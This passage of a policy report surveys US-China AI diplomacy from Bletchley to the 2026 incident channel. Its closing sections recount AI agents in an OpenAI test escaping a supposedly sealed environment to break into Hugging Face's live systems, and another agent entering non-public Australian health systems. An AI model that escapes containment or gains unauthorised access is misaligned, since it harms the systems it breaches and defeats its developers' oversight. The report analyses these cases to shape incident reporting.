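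American scientists can still take part. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees from the United States, and members serve in a personal capacity. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the panel must publish an annual assessment of the evidence until its term ends in February 2029.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) combines a briefing on that summer's meetings with notes from a private discussion among experts. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' preference helps explain why China's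 emphasis on capacity is popular at the UN. It also makes a forum of 193 countries an unlikely place for Washington and Beijing to settle a dispute about hacking.

The panel presented its first report at the meeting. The panel found that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle, it also found, doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments have so far agreed to hold only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

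Meanwhile, China and the United States are each building their own groups. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and that speakers in their discussion thought it was mostly for show. The United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. The same speakers wondered what it offered its members.

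### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took on the practical work on testing, and held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members compare testing methods and sometimes test a model together.

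In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model from Meta to see whether they would get similar results. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. These exercises matter because institutes that test the same model differently may argue over differences that come only from their methods. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

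China's absence has more than one cause. The network grew out of a statement that the leaders in Seoul adopted without China, and in 2024 China had no obvious institute to send. CnAISDA, a group of Chinese research institutes, began only in February 2025, at the Paris summit. The strongest objection is probably political, since few American officials would want to show China how they test models' hacking abilities.

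That objection is much weaker for other tests. For example, Chinese institutes could help check how models behave in Chinese without learning much about cyberattacks. Excluding China also encourages it to organise testing elsewhere. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. Two groups of countries could end up with incompatible tests. Tanner and colleagues report a similar worry that the United States and China may split over standards for AI agents.

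### The International AI Safety Report

The most useful product of the Bletchley summit may be the review of the science of AI risk that governments there backed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, leads the review. His team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The review follows the model of climate science, in which researchers summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments.

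The US and China both took part in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The US Commerce Department appeared in it, and the senior advisers included the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang alongside several Americans. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel for the second edition, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists China among them.

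According to Bengio, the United States commented on earlier drafts of that edition but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the Trump administration disliked the content or was withdrawing from another international project, as it had from the Paris climate agreement the month before. The panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so joining it would not have committed the United States to anything. American scientists still contributed as individuals.

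China had more reason to be pleased. The state newspaper China Daily reported that the 2026 edition highlighted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Governments like to see their policies in international reports, which may be part of why Beijing stays involved.

Some evidence suggests that officials and their advisers use the report. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, cited it in a May 2026 essay to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global problem, and gave Mythos as an example. aisafetychina summarises the essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* and notes that such views are not government policy. California's frontier AI law draws partly on the report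 for its rules on which incidents developers must disclose, according to the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe.

People in the same discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. That would be strong evidence of a shared vocabulary, but the speakers were anonymous and the summary does not name a law. Framework 2.0, which is guidance and not law, instead uses the categories of risks inside the technology, risks from how people apply it, and wider effects on society. The two schemes overlap a good deal, but Chinese and American officials could still classify the same incident differently.

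### What scientists agreed among themselves

Some scientists wanted to go much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 and brought together leading Western and Chinese researchers, including Bengio, Yao and Zhang. The participants issued a joint statement after each meeting.

- At Ditchley Park in 2023, they called for governments to register the most capable models and define lines that developers must not cross.
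- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed such lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, deceive their makers, or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked countries to prepare together for AI emergencies and to pay for research into verification.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to demonstrate that advanced systems would stay under human control before deploying them.

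The Beijing statement addresses hacking most directly. It would rule out any system that could by itself carry out a cyberattack causing serious financial loss or comparable harm. Like other limits on what a system can do, this one would be very hard to verify. In 2026, AI agents came much closer to the limit than they were when the scientists proposed it, and there is no public sign that either government has adopted it.

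The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 was more modest. Singapore's government organised a meeting there for more than 100 people to decide which research on AI safety mattered most. Participants came from 11 countries and included people from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use, and looked for topics on which competitors would gain from sharing results. Much of this resembles the low-risk research that Bucknall and colleagues identified. The consensus doesn't oblige Washington or Beijing to fund any of this research.

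American and Chinese researchers also write papers together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Bengio, Yao, Zhang and American co-authors, urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Stanford University's AI Index found that joint American-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 and outnumbered those of any other pair of countries, though growth had slowed to about 2% a year by 2021. These figures cover every kind of AI paper, so they are a better guide to how many researchers know each other than to how much they work together on safety.

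American and Chinese researchers can write such papers together because they publish everything. An American who works with a Chinese colleague on how to detect deception in a model gives Beijing only what it could read a few months later. Because the work is public, joint papers leave out the most sensitive questions about hacking.

### Track II talks

In unofficial talks, scholars and former officials discuss what their governments might accept and then report back. None of them can commit a government, so they can try out an idea and drop it without embarrassment.

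The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS have held such talks on AI and security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, led them in the early years. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. They also compared what each side means by common AI terms, which was useful because translations that look exact can still mislead. Separately, the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, brought staff of OpenAI and Anthropic together with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with both governments' knowledge.

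Two ideas from these circles later appeared in official agreements. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xiao, of CISS, proposed ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and the governments agreed on an incident channel that September.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Track II talks were responsible. Human control of nuclear weapons was already American policy, and governments have used hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis, so officials could easily have arrived at both ideas without them. The official Geneva talks of May 2024, held between the early Track II meetings and the nuclear agreement, may have mattered more. Stronger evidence would be an unusual detail or phrase that appeared first in a Track II paper and then in an official text, but the public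 record contains no clear example.

Unofficial talks at least show negotiators where the other side will resist. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that the two countries could exchange methods for evaluating models and reports of safety incidents. But she warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone, according to aisafetychina. Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, proposed extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and working out more detailed rules under it, but he considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. An American official who read both scholars would know not to open with a ban or a finished American draft.

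### Do declarations without duties change anything?

The British government, which hosted the summit, called the declaration "a landmark agreement" in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). Critics reply that the declaration is worth little because it contains no promise that a country could break, and much of what has happened since 2023 supports their view.

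By 2026, the summit text no longer mentioned the concern about catastrophic harm that both governments had expressed at Bletchley. The United States did not block the creation of the UN panel but then voted against its members. Z.ai missed its deadline for a safety framework and then published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's testers could bypass. The declaration also did not keep the two governments talking about AI, as their official exchange stopped for two years after May 2024. It resumed as a result of trade negotiations and after a sudden jump in AI hacking ability, neither of which had much to do with Bletchley.

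Defenders of such texts can answer that duties were never on offer in 2023, and that the summit created institutions and habits that were useful later. The argument is most convincing for the institutions. Britain launched what is now AISI at the summit, and AISI's tests are among the best public evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones in hacking. The summit also led to Bengio's report, which advisers to both governments read. But Britain could have founded its institute without a declaration, and China plays no part in running it.

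The claim about contacts is plausible but hard to test. The same few dozen people keep appearing among the safety report's authors, the signatories of the scientists' statements and the participants in Track II talks. Officials who suddenly need to reach a Chinese expert on AI agents now have names to call, but they may not call them, given how little they had dealt with China's safety researchers by mid-2026. Tanner and colleagues also found experts sceptical that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

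Shared terms should be the easiest benefit to find, but the results are mixed. Scholars in both countries now write about misuse, loss of control and frontier models in much the same way. Their governments use shared terms less consistently. When they set up the SI Dialogue in September 2026, they could not agree on what to call its subject, and a month later American agencies defined a "control incident" without consulting China.

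## What have the two governments agreed directly?

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. Diplomatic talks in May 2024 produced no agreement, but the two presidents have since reached understandings about AI at four meetings. These understandings are short, and none limits what either country may build.

| Meeting | Who led | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; the Chinese foreign ministry | Two separate accounts and no agreement |
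| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | A line on human control of nuclear weapons use, in both governments' accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | An agreement to open government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | The SI Dialogue and a planned incident channel, in two parallel statements |
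| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military AI, known only from Bessent's spoken account |

### The Geneva talks

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023), a Greek report based on Xinhua, adds that Chinese observers welcomed the decision but urged Washington to end its crackdown on Chinese technology companies.

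The first meeting took another six months to arrange and was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao led the Chinese side. He ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so he worked mainly on relations with the United States.

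The two governments published separate accounts of the discussion and issued no joint text. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and that it wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing the technology. Both called the discussion constructive, but they set no date for a second round.

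American officials had said before the Geneva talks that they would not negotiate over US technology controls, one of Beijing's main concerns. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, writes that past US-China efforts have sometimes turned into "energetic airings of grievances", and the two accounts of Geneva suggest that these talks came close to doing the same.

Asia Society attributes the end of the talks to the change of administration in January 2025, but that is only part of the explanation. The Biden administration had eight months left after Geneva and did not hold another round. The two sides had not agreed on a shared problem, so officials had little to follow up.

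### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having accepted it.

Neither president had to give up much to make this promise. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022, and no government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. Kimmel cites the 2024 nuclear work as a model for later talks because the two sides picked one well-defined issue.

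The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still read the radar data and warn a president that missiles are on the way, and a president with ten minutes to respond might have little choice but to believe it. Biden and Xi did not define "control" or say how either country could check the other's compliance. The promise also does not cover hacking. An AI agent that broke into a warning system and disabled it might make a human more likely to use a nuclear weapon, but the agent would not have made that decision itself.

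### Beijing, and the part Mythos played

The two governments held no further official talks on AI until 2026. At their Beijing summit that May, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. This time the subject came up through the Treasury-led trade negotiations.

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview the month before, and there is some evidence that the model helped revive the subject. Bessent wanted to keep such models away from non-state actors, and the Chinese think tank CICIR cited Mythos in its essay on AI risk that month.

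The presidents might have discussed AI even without Mythos. Kimmel points out that both governments may want AI talks partly to add a "deliverable" to an otherwise contentious summit document. Mythos better explains what the talks were about than why they happened. The earlier Geneva talks covered AI risk in general, whereas Bessent spoke about criminals and hackers getting hold of powerful models.

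The May agreement left almost everything else undecided, and Kimmel still found few details as the September summit approached. The presidents' plan for a Board of Trade, which would negotiate tariff cuts, moved faster. Washington asked the public to comment on how the board should work but did not do the same for AI. Kimmel recommends asking companies and scientists which AI safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government taking part. The answers would help negotiators separate problems that require China's cooperation from those the United States could handle alone.

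### The Washington summit

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington began. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system at that meeting, that the two did not discuss chip export controls, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. On Monday, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line".

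The first Chinese accounts were vaguer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

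Keeping chips off the agenda removed one dispute that had divided the delegations in Geneva. But the AI talks are still part of the trade negotiations, and the same two officials lead both, so a dispute over chips could stop the AI talks even if nobody raises chips in them. One advantage over Geneva is that a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier have far more power to commit their governments than the officials who met there.

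Bessent also wanted to discuss "protocols" so that the two countries could agree on the leading dangers. His examples in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers. They did not include hacking by either government.

The White House published its fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council published its statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

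| | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese statement, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Scope | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" of SI | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
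| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials must have worked from a common text. The difference over the date hardly matters, although a meeting in October would have fit only the White House version.

The difference in name could matter more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage does not use it. American officials use the word for AI of every kind, while many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who used the researchers' definition could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident". The two governments can avoid this by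 agreeing on a list of incidents.

Both versions are narrow in scope. The two governments can "exchange views" without handing over test results or information about their models, and the incident channel was still only a plan. The passages do not mention hacking, military AI or model testing. Xi went slightly further when he met Trump on 24 September, proposing that the two countries jointly guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI.

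Before the summit, Kimmel suggested that the presidents should at minimum affirm that catastrophic risks from AI require talks between the two countries, and ideally show that their teams had followed up on the promise made in May. The Manhattan meeting showed that follow-up, but the published AI passages fall short of the minimum because they refer only to "risks" rather than catastrophic risks.

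Even this much agreement was hard to foresee a few weeks earlier. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump had dismissed fears about AI wiping out humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race. Chinese leaders and state media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering meant to help the United States. The two governments could still agree to exchange views because doing so didn't restrict either side's AI development.

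### Larger plans for November

Both sides soon described a fuller agenda than the one in the September text. The most detailed Chinese version came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

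The article lists three possible directions. The two governments could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a major one. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. The third is to put AI governance into a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

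The proposal for consequences is surprising because neither government has publicly accepted any duty to report. It would also be difficult to enforce, since each side would have to discover incidents the other had hidden. Yuyuan Tantian does not formally speak for the Chinese government, so the proposal may be meant to test the American reaction.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator also interviewed for the account, thought that Washington might move slowly but that California could try cooperation first. California can set reporting rules for the many AI companies based there, but American security agencies would decide whether to share details of a serious hacking incident, and the state cannot make promises to Beijing on their behalf.

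Bessent gave the American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide.

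An exchange on testing would go well beyond the September text, but the United States has made one difficult. It withholds the framework for testing hacking abilities from the American public, so it is very unlikely to show it to China. American officials could still share CAISI's published guidance on procedures, the kind of material that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

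Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving three different versions of the agreement.

| Bessent's wording | What it seems to require |
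|---|---|
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | A person takes part in every decision, large or small |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | A person takes part in each major action |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | A person takes part in starting each major operation |

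These versions could differ greatly in practice. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign in the morning, and an AI system then chooses 200 targets without asking anyone. The third version allows this because a person started the operation, the first forbids it, and under the second it depends on whether a single strike is a major action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same question and notes that the American administration has not said how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

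It is also unclear whether the understanding covers hacking. An AI-run attack that cut off a country's electricity might well count as a major military action. But an intelligence service could carry out the same attack, and China's Ministry of State Security is not part of the armed forces.

Bessent's account is the only source for the understanding. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the meeting included it. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account is similar and contains no limits on military systems.

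The Chinese wording fits Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi's sentence could refer to runaway agents in general. Kimmel warns that governments can use words such as "controllability" for different purposes, since one may want to protect users while the other wants to protect its technology industry or national security. The Shenzhen discussions were broader than the nuclear promise made in Lima, but the evidence of what the two sides accepted is much weaker.

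If both governments accepted Bessent's version, it could still be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent. He argued that this pressure could lead commanders to rely on whatever a machine recommends unless someone has already defined which decisions people must make. He also complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios might be a good first task for the two militaries, because they could use invented forces and avoid revealing real plans.

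Trump's comments on Shenzhen seem to conflict. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. But VOA quotes him as telling the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, which would leave little for a joint agreement to cover.

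### The November exchange and the Miami summit

In September, Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen in about two months for the promised exchange. By 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News had reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed a dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. Three days later, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin gave the date only as November.

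It is unclear whether the meeting took place. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story of 1 December, reviews recent US-China relations without mentioning it, but the story is mainly about business, so the omission is weak evidence. The White House could perhaps count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but the reported date suggests that officials had planned a separate one.

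Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year, but there is no public agenda for AI. The clearest sign that issues remain unresolved is in the military talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a second group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

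Both militaries have long experience of accidents between ships and aircraft, which are a much older problem than rogue AI agents. If they need months to agree on a memorandum about those accidents, they are unlikely to agree quickly on AI incidents.

Another deadline is the end of the current trade truce on 10 January 2027, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules, which Beijing called economic coercion. On 30 November, three American departments and agencies warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, which Beijing called a smear. Trade talks have continued through worse disputes, but an AI dialogue that depends on them could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

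The Board of Trade is more established than the AI talks. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November and is setting up a working group on agriculture. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results on it could build trust. Those results could also let both presidents claim success without settling anything about AI.

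### What should the dialogue try to achieve?

The dispute over aims is mainly about how much the two governments should try to control. Warning each other of accidents would leave both free to build whatever AI systems they like, while the most ambitious proposals would restrict development.

| Aim | What each government would have to disclose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | That something went wrong, and some details | Deciding which incidents count |
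| Agree on the main dangers | Its definitions and priorities | Each may leave out dangers it creates |
| Compare testing before release | Its procedures, and perhaps some methods | Good tests also help to build better hacking models |
| Limit development | Its computing power and training runs | Checking would be intrusive, and both want to win |

Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A that would pursue the last of these through agreements by 2029 to declare computing power and pause the training of new models. Supporters can argue that anything less would only improve how governments report accidents while the systems that cause them become more powerful. That worry is reasonable when it comes to AI agents escaping control. But President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kimmel thinks Beijing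 might see a pause as a hidden way to contain China and is reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control requires.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each country can imagine that a limit would make it lose the race. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

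Most specialists who spoke to VOA had more practical aims. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, concentrates on incidents that cross borders, such as an agent breaking into the other country's websites. He thinks a channel for discussing incidents could remain useful in tense periods if both sides can protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also discuss which emergencies the two governments should tell each other about. None of these proposals would require either country to slow its research.

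Some Chinese scholars also favour narrow, specific work. Cai Cuihong suggested exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, while Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear promise. Officials can tell whether they have finished such work, which is a practical advantage over a general discussion of AI safety. But the easiest issues may do little to reduce the larger risks.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI talks move from what happens after an accident to what developers must do before they release a system. On the related question of responsibility, Bessent said that the attack on Hugging Face was the fault of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", and that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

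The two governments could compare such duties without seeing each other's models, because each would enforce them at home. If both required developers to test whether agents can escape, each country would be somewhat safer from the other's mistakes. Neither government could easily tell how well the other enforced its rules, but that is true of most foreign laws. The larger obstacle is that testing remains voluntary in the United States, so Washington would be discussing duties it has so far declined to impose.

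### What veterans of US-China talks think is feasible

Kimmel polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk to test how realistic such ideas seem to people with experience of negotiations. Seven were former American officials who had dealt with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six came from AI safety or Track II work. They scored each of the 12 topics from 1 to 5, first on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and then on how much that progress would reduce serious risks.

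Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly all of them and saw them as more urgent.

The former officials thought that two topics, nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software, were more likely than not to succeed. Only software repair directly concerns hacking, and it was not among the four areas that ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility with value. Those four were AI-assisted weapons threats (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Non-state actors include criminal hackers, so the four areas partly cover hacking. Kimmel recommends that the governments begin with the weapons threats.

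With so few people, small differences mean very little. Suppose the seven officials gave a topic an average score of 3.14, just above the middle of the scale. If one of them changed a 4 to a 2, the average would fall to 2.86, just below it. The former officials were also all American, so the poll can't show what Beijing would find feasible.

The gap between the groups is still informative because it has a plausible explanation. Former officials have seen unrelated crises end useful talks. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It also reduced contact after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. People who join unofficial talks on AI safety probably had more faith in dialogue to begin with,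 and their informal talks avoid many of these interruptions.

The governments have nevertheless started with rogue agents and hackers rather than the weapons threats at the top of Kimmel's list. The most likely reason is that agents had broken into outside computers in July 2026, while no comparable attack with an AI-designed biological weapon had forced officials to respond.

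## How would the AI incident channel work?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about escaped AI agents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who believes it and can act in time. Officials can test a design against the accidents of that summer.

### What the two governments have announced

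Each government announced the channel in one sentence, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an early Chinese state report, has no further details. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident", although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

Bessent has since said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That suggests the warning would come from the country whose model caused the incident.

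| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", and serious ones in Bessent's account | Any threshold |
| Who runs the channel? | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider dialogue | Who receives an alert at three in the morning |
| How fast must a warning come? | "Swiftly", in Bessent's account | A deadline, and when the clock starts |
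| What must an alert contain? | Nothing | Everything |
| Must the other side answer? | Nothing | Whether silence would break the agreement |

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The presidents' Shenzhen meeting brought no public answer, though officials may have settled some of this in private.

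The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue around the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A simple warning line should be acceptable to both governments because it commits neither to the other's larger plan.

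### Two accidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents in an environment it thought was sealed. Nearly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a second-hand account. Hugging Face had found the break-in earlier but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it.

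For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, and the company whose agents had carried it out did not know about it at all. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit EleutherAI, as saying that the same attack by a Chinese model would have counted as "an act of cyberwarfare". A channel that carries only warnings would not have helped Hugging Face, because the victim's government also needs a way to ask the other government whether the attack came from its country.

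An earlier case took much longer to come out. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI agent entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September.

That was between an American company and a friendly government. The 84 days include whatever time OpenAI took to notice the access and then to tell anyone. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the problem would shorten only the delay in reporting. In the Hugging Face case, a 24-hour deadline would have led to a warning on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

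### Which incidents would count?

An AI agent gaining unauthorised access could trigger use of the channel, as in Paul Triolo's example of an agent breaking into the other country's websites. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

These two triggers and the American proposal to report threats to national security would each catch different cases. The table applies all three to the two OpenAI accidents, as if each had crossed between the United States and China, and to a third case that did involve both countries.

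| Trigger | Agents attack a company's servers | An agent reads non-public files | An AI error misleads a military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Only if the damage is serious | No | Only if a clash follows |
| Threat to national security | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays the third case from a CNN report. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The error probably came closer to causing a fight between the two countries than anything that happened at Hugging Face, even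 though no agent had escaped or broken into anything.

An incident channel would help only a little with such a mistake. Washington could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but officers who believed the report would not have wanted to alert the ship. Requiring people to check AI-written intelligence before acting on it would help more.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Accidents are much easier to start with, because a government has some reason to admit that a company lost control of an agent but very little reason to report an attack it ordered itself. Criminal attacks are harder than accidents but easier than government-ordered attacks, since both governments may want to stop them but may disagree about who was behind them.

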